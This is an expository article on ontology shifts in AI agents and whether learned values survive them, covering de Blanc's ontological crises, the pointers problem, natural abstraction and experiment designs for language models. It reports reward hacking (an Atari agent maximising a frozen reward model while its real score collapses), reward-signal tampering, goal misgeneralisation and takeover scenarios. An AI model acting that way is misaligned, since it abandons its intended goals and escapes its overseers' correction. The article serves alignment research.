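# Experimental designs for inducing ontology shifts in trained language-model agents

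## What it means to change a model's ontology

An agent's ontology is the set of categories it uses to model the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and moves. A physicist thinks in terms of fields and particles at work, but in terms of chairs, neighbours and weather at home. An ontology shift is a change in these categories, as when someone comes to think that there are no persons, only streams of mental events. Learning that a neighbour has moved away is not an ontology shift, because the new belief uses the old categories.

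AI researchers study such shifts because they might affect an AI system's goals. A goal is about something the system has to represent in its model of the world. If further learning changes that model, the goal may end up attached to the wrong thing, or to nothing. On the fragility view, ontology shifts can detach learned values from what the designers meant them to be about, while on the robustness view, the values will mostly stay attached. Few published experiments were designed to test either view, so most of the evidence comes from work done for other purposes.

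The picture itself is called a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The ontology is the world model's vocabulary, and the model also contains all the particular claims that the vocabulary can express. A goal ranks the outcomes that the world model predicts. The goal's intended referent is the thing in the world that the designers meant it to be about before any shift.

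*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses a machine for making diamonds to illustrate two ways designers can fail to identify what a term refers to. They may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this but not know which part of the machine's world model represents diamonds.

### De Blanc's problem and his proposed solution

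The standard formulation comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). Its agents have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The programmers write this rule over the states of a model they understand. For example, they might use classical physics and define the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, its new model does not contain the classical states that the rule takes as input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology, and the agent cannot plan until something repairs the goal.

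One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent may tamper with it.

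His own proposal is to translate utilities from the old model to the new one. He considers only small models with a finite list of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. He looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution.

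Everything depends on choosing φ well. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and never on the names of the states, and that it come close to a perfect one-to-one match when the models are nearly identical. He therefore looks for two translations at once, φ from new to old and φ⁻¹ from old to new (the second need not be a true inverse), such that either model can stand in for the other. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, translate back, and the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. The program searches for the pair that makes this total as small as possible:

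Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices. The divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tries this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best φ from ten runs of the search was this, with each column showing how one new square translates into old ones:

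| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the old utilities through the table gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The goal came through intact, even though the map is inexact, because the valued square has its own observation, which identifies it. A step right from the middle of the real corridor always leads to the fourth square. Going through the translation, the old model predicts the fourth square with a probability of only about 36%, and the right end with about 50%. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, which looks just like old square 3, the same table would have given utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so an agent that had wanted one particular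 square would also value its neighbour, about half as much.

De Blanc's formulation of the problem has lasted better than his solution. He calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also needs a complete list of the states in both models, which nobody has for any system of practical interest.

### Reduction, splitting, merging and elimination

Philosophers and psychologists of science studied changes of category for decades before anyone applied the idea to machines. Thagard (1990) argues that conceptual change involves more than revising beliefs and comes in degrees, up to a wholesale reorganisation of concepts. Four kinds of shift matter most for experiments on values, and each would change a table like de Blanc's in a different way.

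In a reduction, a familiar thing turns out to consist of something else, as the heat of a body turns out to be the disordered motion of its molecules. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, someone who valued warmth should go on valuing it under the new description, because the moving molecules are the heat. A given agent may not respond this way, but the history of physics is somewhat encouraging. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept of temperature kept its identity through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, though he acknowledges that others read the case differently. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that everything humans value belongs to high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, so human values can survive upheavals in fundamental physics. In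 a footnote they add that they would also like to know what happens when the high level shifts. A reduction that preserves the valued category is therefore a mild test of how an agent's values respond to an ontology shift.

Splitting one kind into two is a harsher change. *On differentiation* (Smith, Carey and Wiser, 1985) gives the example of the chemist Joseph Black separating heat from temperature. In de Blanc's scheme, two new states that both behave like the old one would each inherit its full value, which is sometimes wrong. Arbital describes people who valued "warmth" and counted both chilli peppers and fireplaces as warm. After learning that the two have nothing physical in common, they might value both, or they might decide that they had only ever cared about the fireplace. The diamond-making machine has a smaller version of this problem when it learns about neutrons and must decide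 whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Physics does not determine the answer in such cases, so an experimenter who uses a split has to say in advance which new kind the designers meant.

Concepts can also merge. In another of Smith, Carey and Wiser's examples, Galileo collapsed Aristotle's natural and artificial motion into a single concept. A rule that gave natural motion special treatment would then have no separate category to apply to. De Blanc's method handles a merger by averaging, as it did with the middle square of the corridor.

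Elimination removes a category without replacing it, as when an agent concludes that there are no souls. The human example in LessWrong's entry on ontological crises is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences from what remains. If an agent's task was to save souls, the search in de Blanc's scheme might match souls to whatever in the new model behaves most like them, or it might match them to nothing. In the second case, every outcome would score the same and the goal would give the agent no basis for choosing an action.

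Whether a discovery reduces a concept or eliminates it is partly a matter of attitude. Arbital gives the example of the claim "There is really no such thing as heat!", which expresses a decision to stop caring about warm things, though it sounds like a report from physics. Two textbooks could agree on every measurement, yet one could present the discovery as explaining what heat is and the other as showing that heat doesn't exist. Anyone who writes training text to cause an ontology shift makes this choice, knowingly or not, in every sentence.

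These four kinds do not cover every change in ontology. Newton turned weight from a simple property into a relation between bodies. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes how learners regroup the sun with the stars and the earth with the planets. Thagard distinguishes nine degrees of conceptual change. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal model of eight of them and left out the most radical, in which the outward interpretation of a whole system of concepts changes at once.

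### How developers build a language-model agent

In De Blanc's setup, programmers write the agent's first ontology by hand, but nobody writes one for a language model. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, are numbers that training adjusts. As text passes through the network, each layer computes a new pattern of numbers, called internal activations, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). While the model runs, the weights stay fixed and the activations vary with the input.

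According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then makes it useful. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and use reinforcement learning to reward desirable outputs and penalise bad ones, based on human judgements or automatic checks such as whether code runs. To make an agent, they surround the model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser or other tools, and lets it plan and act over many steps.

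A language model's ontology comes from pretraining. Text is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu explains how one objective can teach a network both to predict the world and to act in it. If an episode is written as a task followed by alternating observations and actions, the same network learns to model the world by predicting the observations and to choose what to do by predicting the actions. Zhu also warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods, so experimenters cannot assume that a language model has a coherent world model in every domain.

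Experimenters can put new text in the model's input, change its weights, or alter its activations while it runs. Methods for changing the weights include continued pretraining (more next-word training on a new body of text) and synthetic document finetuning (training on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim).

### Four changes that look alike from outside

Suppose an agent schedules procedures for a marine laboratory, and its training has made it refuse to hurt animals. After an experimental intervention, it books a painful operation on an octopus. At least four changes could explain this.

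A model may have a new belief that uses its old categories, for example that octopuses cannot feel pain. Context alone can change what a model treats as true, without any change to its weights. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers and tool choices before and after they read additional material, and found shifts. Because the method asks the same question both times, it detects new answers but cannot by itself reveal new categories. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, distinguishes an "ontic shift", which is a new belief about whether a particular entity exists, from an "ontological shift", which adds, drops or reshapes an entire class of entities.

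After an ontology shift, an agent might no longer have a category for animals. It might instead sort organisms by the layout of their nervous tissue and put octopuses in a group that the old rule never mentioned. The agent would still know at least as much about octopuses as before.

The agent may instead have a new persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The marine agent might be simulating a Victorian anatomist. A change of persona can closely resemble a change of worldview. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that, after being trained to use archaic bird names, also stated that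 the United States has 38 states. On their reading, the training had made the Assistant a nineteenth-century character.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the difference in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then scored statements with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, on a scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths. The models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time, but scores for false claims the characters would have believed, such as that the aether carries light, rose by only 0.05. Training that induced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to general misconduct, raised scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon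 and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track how plausible a sentence sounds, but the gap between 0.05 and 0.28 is hard to explain by wording.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's persona by accident. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on the characters' traits, including quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Documents meant to teach a new biology could similarly make the Assistant callous if the biologists in them are callous. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that internal features keep roughly the same meanings after post-training. If that holds generally, ordinary fine-tuning on behaviour is likely to change a model's persona rather than its ontology.

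The last possibility is that the agent's values have changed. The agent still classifies the octopus as it did before and still expects it to suffer, but no longer gives the suffering any weight. An experimenter who aimed for an ontology shift would be wrong to count this as detached values, because the intervention changed the values directly, not through the agent's categories.

### Restating the problem for learned dispositions

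A language model has no explicit list of states with a utility assigned to each, in its weights or anywhere else, so it has no utility function that could become undefined in de Blanc's literal sense. Researchers can always fit a utility function to the model's behaviour, but this proves little about the model itself. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that a classical theorem of decision theory lets an observer assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent's behaviour, and that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random.

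A trained model has dispositions to refuse some requests, protect some things, and choose some actions over others across many situations. These dispositions keep operating during an ontology shift, since the model still outputs a next token and an agent built on it still acts. De Blanc asked what value the old goal gives to the new states. For a language model, the question becomes which things in the world its dispositions respond to after the shift, and whether those things are still the intended referent. The difficulty of tying a goal to real things, when training can act only on the agent's model of them, is known as the pointers problem.

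The restated problem is messier than the original in two respects. De Blanc could replace the world model and hold the goal fixed because they were separate objects. In a language model, the same weights encode both, so an intervention aimed at one may disturb the other. Training also rarely replaces one ontology with another. A model trained on both Aristotle and Newton can use either vocabulary, and new training text may only add a third, which the model uses when the prompt resembles that text but not when it chooses actions.

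A model's dispositions can also change without any intervention on its ontology. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored models on Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Letting the models reason step by step before answering shifted their scores on all ten, most of all on hedonism and achievement. A change in a model's choices after an ontology shift is therefore weak evidence of the shift's effect without a comparison model that kept its old categories and reasoned under the same conditions.

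## The case that changed categories would detach learned values

The argument for the fragility view has four premises. First, an agent's values are about things it can only infer, so they depend on its world model. Second, a more capable system will model the world with different variables. Third, training makes a value only as precise as the training cases required. Fourth, a system that searches hard for the best outcome will find cases where the value doesn't match what it was meant to refer to. These premises come from several alignment researchers, not all of whom accept all four.

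### Values are about hidden variables

In *The Pointers Problem*, published in 2020, John Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. Call the variables in that model X and the person's utility function u. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

which is the utility that the person expects on average from taking action a. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Even trees and cars are latent in this sense, because the eyes receive only light. People's values are mostly about these inferred things, and about their real state rather than anyone's estimate of it. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out.

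A machine that learns from people's judgements has access only to their estimates of what the world is like. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures leave out, so the person ranks it equal to the others. If a few pictures show mass graves, probably in news photographs, the AI may conclude that people object to genocide only when the press reports it. Asking people to rank proposed actions instead does not solve this, because an action may not fit people's world model at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

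The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables that someone's values are about. Sometimes no such variable exists, as when the values are about ghosts. Wentworth expects "tree" to correspond to something real, because studying one tree helps predict others, and an alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern.

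Wentworth's problem involves two minds, a person's and a machine's, while the fragility view applies it to a single mind before and after an ontology shift. That may be an easier case, since the system may still have its old model to consult. A commenter on Arbital raised a related objection: if a system learned from experience what a programmer is, it can use the same process to work out what programmers are under a new theory of physics, so its beliefs about the word will probably adjust without help. The commenter suspected that the problem was an artefact of examples like the diamond-making machine, where it is tempting to write a goal by hand into a fixed model, but granted that getting agents to care about the real world is a genuine difficulty.

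Nobody writes a language model's goals by hand, so the objection has some force here. But it is fairly easy to test whether a model's dispositions depend on hidden variables. An experimenter could give an agent two descriptions of an operation on an animal that are nearly identical, except that the drug stops pain in one and only stops movement in the other. If the agent's choice changes with that detail, its disposition depends on its world model, as the premise requires. An agent that reacts only to words like "surgery" might keep its disposition through an ontology shift, but only because that disposition never depended on the ontology.

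### More capable systems will use different variables

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, has described AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth interprets this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world arrive at mostly the same high-level concepts. He then works out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

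In the extreme version, the system could not represent human concepts faithfully, even in translation. It could not have human values, nor could it reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what they meant. A system that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own concept of humans, and might replace people with something easier to maintain. Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. But he gives only about 10–20% to the hypothesis that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, and thinks it more likely that most human concepts do translate, so citing him for the fragility view means relying on a premise he thinks is probably false.

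In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky made his claim a matter of degree. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a poorer match for concepts about actions and the uses of things, and the poorest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example of a reflective concept is whether something is "easy to understand". An AI for which nothing is an effort may have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different classes of method work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective. If he is right, an experiment could find that a model keeps its goals about diamonds or temperature through every ontology shift tried, and still reveal little about whether it would keep a value such as kindness.

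Other commenters disputed which concepts are reflective. One listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not, and another replied that people disagree about who is married, depending on how they weigh religion, law and custom. A third argued that any AI that predicts people well will need a fairly explicit representation of their values, because treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict them, but saw no reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble those values. Replying about a year and a half later, Wentworth made a similar point about "easy to understand", saying that an AI might have the human concept for modelling humans without using it as humans do.

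An AI could therefore have human concepts without acting on them. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a possible superhuman system whose circuits mostly predict the world in the system's own terms, while a separate set uses a more human-like ontology only to predict people. Such a system might answer every question about loyalty correctly using only the second set of circuits, so an experimenter would have to look at what it did when loyalty was at stake.

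Theoretical work on shared concepts has mostly dealt with easier cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and his collaborator for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. A commenter there proposed honesty as a test. People who put out poisoned bait deceive the ants that carry it home, but we would hardly call those people dishonest, probably because we don't think of ants as agents we communicate with. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with humans in the same way. Its concept of honesty could then remain intact but no longer apply to us.

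According to Arbital, the problem should appear long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learns that they are made of something unexpected. Experiments on present models cannot show which variables a far more capable system will use, but they can test Yudkowsky's graded prediction, for example by measuring whether concepts like loyalty drift further from human usage than concepts like electron as models become more capable. An experimenter can also impose new categories on a model and observe what happens to its values, but the result doesn't show whether a model would arrive at such categories by itself.

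### Training leaves values imprecise

The alignment researcher Jozdien asks readers to imagine an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and wants to know if animals have souls. A modern person who thinks the altruist really cares about something other than souls could explain theories of welfare and moral status, though the altruist may not stay to hear them. Alternatively, the modern person could answer yes or no based on what the altruist does care about, and translate any later questions in the same way. The altruist has a real concern but expresses it through a concept that corresponds poorly to anything in the world.

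Jozdien argues that a trained system may be in the altruist's position, because it learns a concept only as accurately as its training objective demands. If engineers then find the model's concept of human welfare and aim the system at it, the target is only as good as that concept. Jozdien suggests re-aiming the system throughout training, so that the concept improves along with the system's other abilities. One critic replied that moral status is about as confused an idea as the soul, which would put both the person giving the answer and the designers of an AI in much the same position as the altruist.

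Nate Soares makes a stronger claim in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects trained minds to care about odd correlates of the training signal rather than what their developers trained them to care about. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but did not make them prefer whatever food they believed would help them do so. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers that natural selection could never have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, whereas current AIs understand what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

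An experiment with a simple video game gives the premise some support. In a 2022 interview on episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Stuart Armstrong describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the far right. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the right. Training had rewarded them for reaching the coin, but this had always coincided with reaching the right-hand end. Only the coin's position changed, so the experiment did not involve an ontology shift.

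An ontology shift can also raise questions that no training case covered, as carbon-14 did for the diamond-making machine. Arbital compares that case to the moral status of chimpanzees. Someone who divides the world into people and everything else may never need to decide about chimpanzees. Once they think of minds as made of parts, they find that chimpanzees have only some of them, and any new definition of "person" in terms of those parts settles how much chimpanzees matter.

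This premise is the easiest of the four to test experimentally. An experimenter can train a model on cases where two features always coincide, then shift the ontology so that they separate, and see which feature the model still protects. Repeating the experiment with some training cases that already separate the features would test the premise directly, because those cases should make the value less likely to detach. Pretraining complicates both experiments, since the model has probably already read about the difference between the features.

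### Armstrong on concepts that break down

Armstrong uses the term model splintering for when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and concept extrapolation for when an agent extends them to that situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term value extrapolation when the concept is a preference, a reward function or a goal. Armstrong places all such changes on one continuum, from mild cases, such as deciding whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to changes of ontology, where it may be unclear what to do.

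A concept can have one obvious successor or several. The everyday idea of temperature led to both a quantity in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the study of how warmth feels. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, gives the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia existed, this person could hold both loyalties. When it broke up, the loyalties conflicted, and nothing in the person's earlier commitments determined which to keep.

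Armstrong's formal version, like de Blanc's, translates between two models and compares their probabilities. The old model might describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and the new one by bouncing atoms. If the probabilities agree, the new model is a pure refinement of the old. If the gas contains several types of atom, the probabilities may disagree, which reveals an error in the old model. Armstrong says he does not know whether this is useful except as a thinking tool.

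Armstrong has also turned the idea into a benchmark. It is based on an example in which every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". An AI whose reward depends on this distinction then gains the ability to change the text, so the text and the expressions no longer match. The task is to notice the mismatch and propose several possible meanings of the reward. Armstrong thinks it is harder to generate the right meaning than to choose it from the list. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar algorithm, which uses unlabelled data from the new environment to help extend concepts to it.

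Unlabelled data can also determine which candidates are worth considering. In Armstrong's example, each image shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would distinguish the images equally well. Only further images, such as a zero above a one, show which features can vary independently. Text that teaches a language model a new ontology may work the same way, in that the distinctions its writers choose to describe would influence which readings of the old value the model considers.

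Armstrong says that no theory shows extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that the question is more experimental than theoretical, so he does not clearly support the fragility view. His favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. By his own account, votes for women went against what the phrase's writers intended. An experiment that used their intentions as the standard would therefore count the change as a failure, though most people now regard it as moral progress.

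### Strong optimisation finds the gap

A small error in a value may do little harm while an agent stays in familiar situations. The last premise is that a capable agent will leave them, because it searches for whatever scores best and the highest scores may lie where the value is wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example from Atari games. Researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts how good a situation is, then froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

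The same work gives a reason to worry more about values than about abilities. An agent's skills may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, but further training can sometimes restore them if the reward model is still intact. If the reward model is damaged, there is no intact standard to train against. Armstrong attributes to Soares the related idea that at some point capabilities will generalise much more easily than goals.

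People may be unable to imagine the outcomes a powerful optimiser will find. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* pictures humans who serve ants and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. These humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies so that they can enjoy spearing them. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. In another scenario, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and leave it exactly as it is, while they take over other planets to protect it. The ants' concept of the hill keeps its original meaning here, but it is still unclear that they would have wanted the result.

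Armstrong once sorted ontological crises by how dangerous they would be in an AI with an explicit utility function:

| Effect of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility is scrambled, and it cannot influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility is scrambled, and it can influence the result | People may detect the change | Very high |
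| Its utility gains a lot of noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility gains a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

Total confusion is unlikely because the AI's own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis. Some readers thought the table was too optimistic about scrambled goals. One pointed out that an AI that cared only about moving a speck of dust on some improbable planet would still take over the universe, in case the planet existed. Another warned that if the main goal stopped working, subsystems such as a memory manager might keep acting coherently and come to direct the whole system.

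The row of the table that describes the most dangerous outcome is the one where the AI's goals look almost normal. An experiment that checks only whether a model becomes confused or stops refusing harmful requests could miss this outcome. It also needs conflict cases, in which following the old description and protecting what it was meant to refer to require different actions.

Carlsmith questions whether a gap in an AI's values must lead to disaster. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, so it does not see as people do, but it may still work well on the pictures it is normally given. Similarly, an AI with alien motives will behave oddly on some inputs, but not necessarily on the ones that matter or by seizing power. Carlsmith thinks the older arguments assume an AI with unlimited power that optimises its values as hard as it can. He would aim instead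 for AIs that follow instructions safely.

Experimenters can vary how hard an agent optimises by changing the number of plans it chooses from. After an ontology shift, they could have it choose the best of four plans by its own judgement, then the best of a thousand, and measure the effect on the intended referent. If the damage grew with the number of plans, and faster than in a model that had kept its old categories, that would support the premise at the scale tested. No experiment on present models can reach the level of optimisation Yudkowsky has in mind.

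## The case that learned values would survive

People who hold the robustness view generally accept that an AI's categories will change as it learns, but have several separate reasons to expect its values to survive the change. Some of these reasons show only that a model would still understand human values after an ontology shift, not that it would act on them.

### Different learners may find the same categories

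If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, most human concepts will remain expressible in whatever ontology an AI adopts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) mention some everyday evidence for the hypothesis in *Natural Latents*. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. But two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another's.

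Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Both variables must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the variable's value, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any better. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if you could work out its value from either part alone. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is close to one, since you can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one chunk barely helps you predict those in a distant chunk.

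The main theorem is that Λᴮ determines Λᴬ, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent. If Alice can recover her variable from either part alone, it is information that the parts share, and Bob's variable must contain everything they share. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

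For an ontology shift, Alice can stand for the old theory and Bob for the new one. Her concepts are safe if they are natural latents over parts of the world that her theory predicted correctly. This fits the history of temperature well, but it does not help with souls, and natural latents do not always exist. Even when the guarantee holds, it only ensures that Bob can calculate her concepts. If he uses X₁ as his hidden variable, he has all the information he needs to calculate the temperature, but he may never do so. An agent in Bob's position could express the old value without having any variable that the value is attached to.

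Studies of neural networks offer some evidence that learners converge. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence was an artefact of network size. Wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the two networks' inputs no longer corresponded, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only scores above that level.

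They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. It lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many the two lists share. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but did not clearly match them better on the distances between items.

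*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern using a distance measure that allows for curvature in each network's representation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such measures in a lattice in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They place the original hypothesis at the top, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

Agreement about neighbours is still substantial evidence for the robustness view, because it suggests that very different learners group similar things together. But two networks could agree on every neighbour and still draw the edge of a category in different places, and an agent needs that edge to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The networks in these comparisons also learned from pictures and text made by people, which may be part of why they agree. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments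 might agree with them less.

The argument from natural abstraction fails if the concepts that matter most to human values are not natural latents, as Yudkowsky's view of reflective concepts suggests. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a model could understand those values, or at least express them. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky separately doubted that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, and guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth replied that he did not expect machine learning to do so either.

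### Language models practise translating between ontologies

A language model learns to predict text by people who disagreed about what exists. To continue a letter from an 18th-century chemist, it helps to know both what the chemist believed about phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, and what was really happening in the chemist's experiments. Post-training also rewards the model for helping users who hold false beliefs. Someone who asks which crystal cures headaches probably wants the headache to stop, and a good answer must take that into account. Jozdien's altruist, who asks whether animals have souls, presents the same kind of problem, so a language model has had a lot of practice with it.

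Commenters on Wentworth's post debated at length whether this kind of skill is enough. One argued that even an AI with a very strange ontology could work out what people meant by, say, "the company", because it could predict what they would answer if asked. The reply was that an AI that models everything as quantum fields could pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader would mark as correct, without ever using the grader's concepts. When a real person is present, the AI is predicting that person's actual approval, but otherwise it has to rely on whatever internal model of a person its training produced, which may be inaccurate. Another commenter answered that an AI trained on text would constantly have to extract people's opinions from its simulation, so training would have tested this ability heavily.

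The quantum-field AI is a deliberately extreme case. Today's language models learn about people from human writing, so they do not have to reconstruct them from physics. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find representations inside current models that humans can recognise. He concedes serious selection effects, since researchers are more likely to report what they can interpret.

This argument is mostly about understanding, though it also bears on behavior, because a model that follows instructions acts on its interpretation of them. But interpreting a request from someone with an outdated ontology differs from applying one's own disposition without being asked. An experimenter could test both after an ontology shift. The model might correctly interpret a farmer's request to keep "animals" from suffering, then neglect the same creatures in a task that doesn't mention them. The argument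 would then hold for the model's understanding but not for its values.

### People change their physics and keep their attachments

One LessWrong commenter was surprised that anybody considers ontology shifts a problem for an agent's goals, because physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Another pointed out how much the students' picture of the world has to change. On one reading of quantum mechanics, the world's history is an exponentially branching tree, with some branches having more weight than others. If the students' attachments survive this change, they must be fairly robust.

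However, the students may never apply their values to the new physics. On one account, people keep their everyday ontology and use the formulas only for certain calculations, so they never have to decide which arrangement of fields counts as a friend. Designers could try to build an agent that works the same way by letting it model the world in any terms but requiring it to assign value only in its original concepts. This would work as long as those concepts still referred to something.

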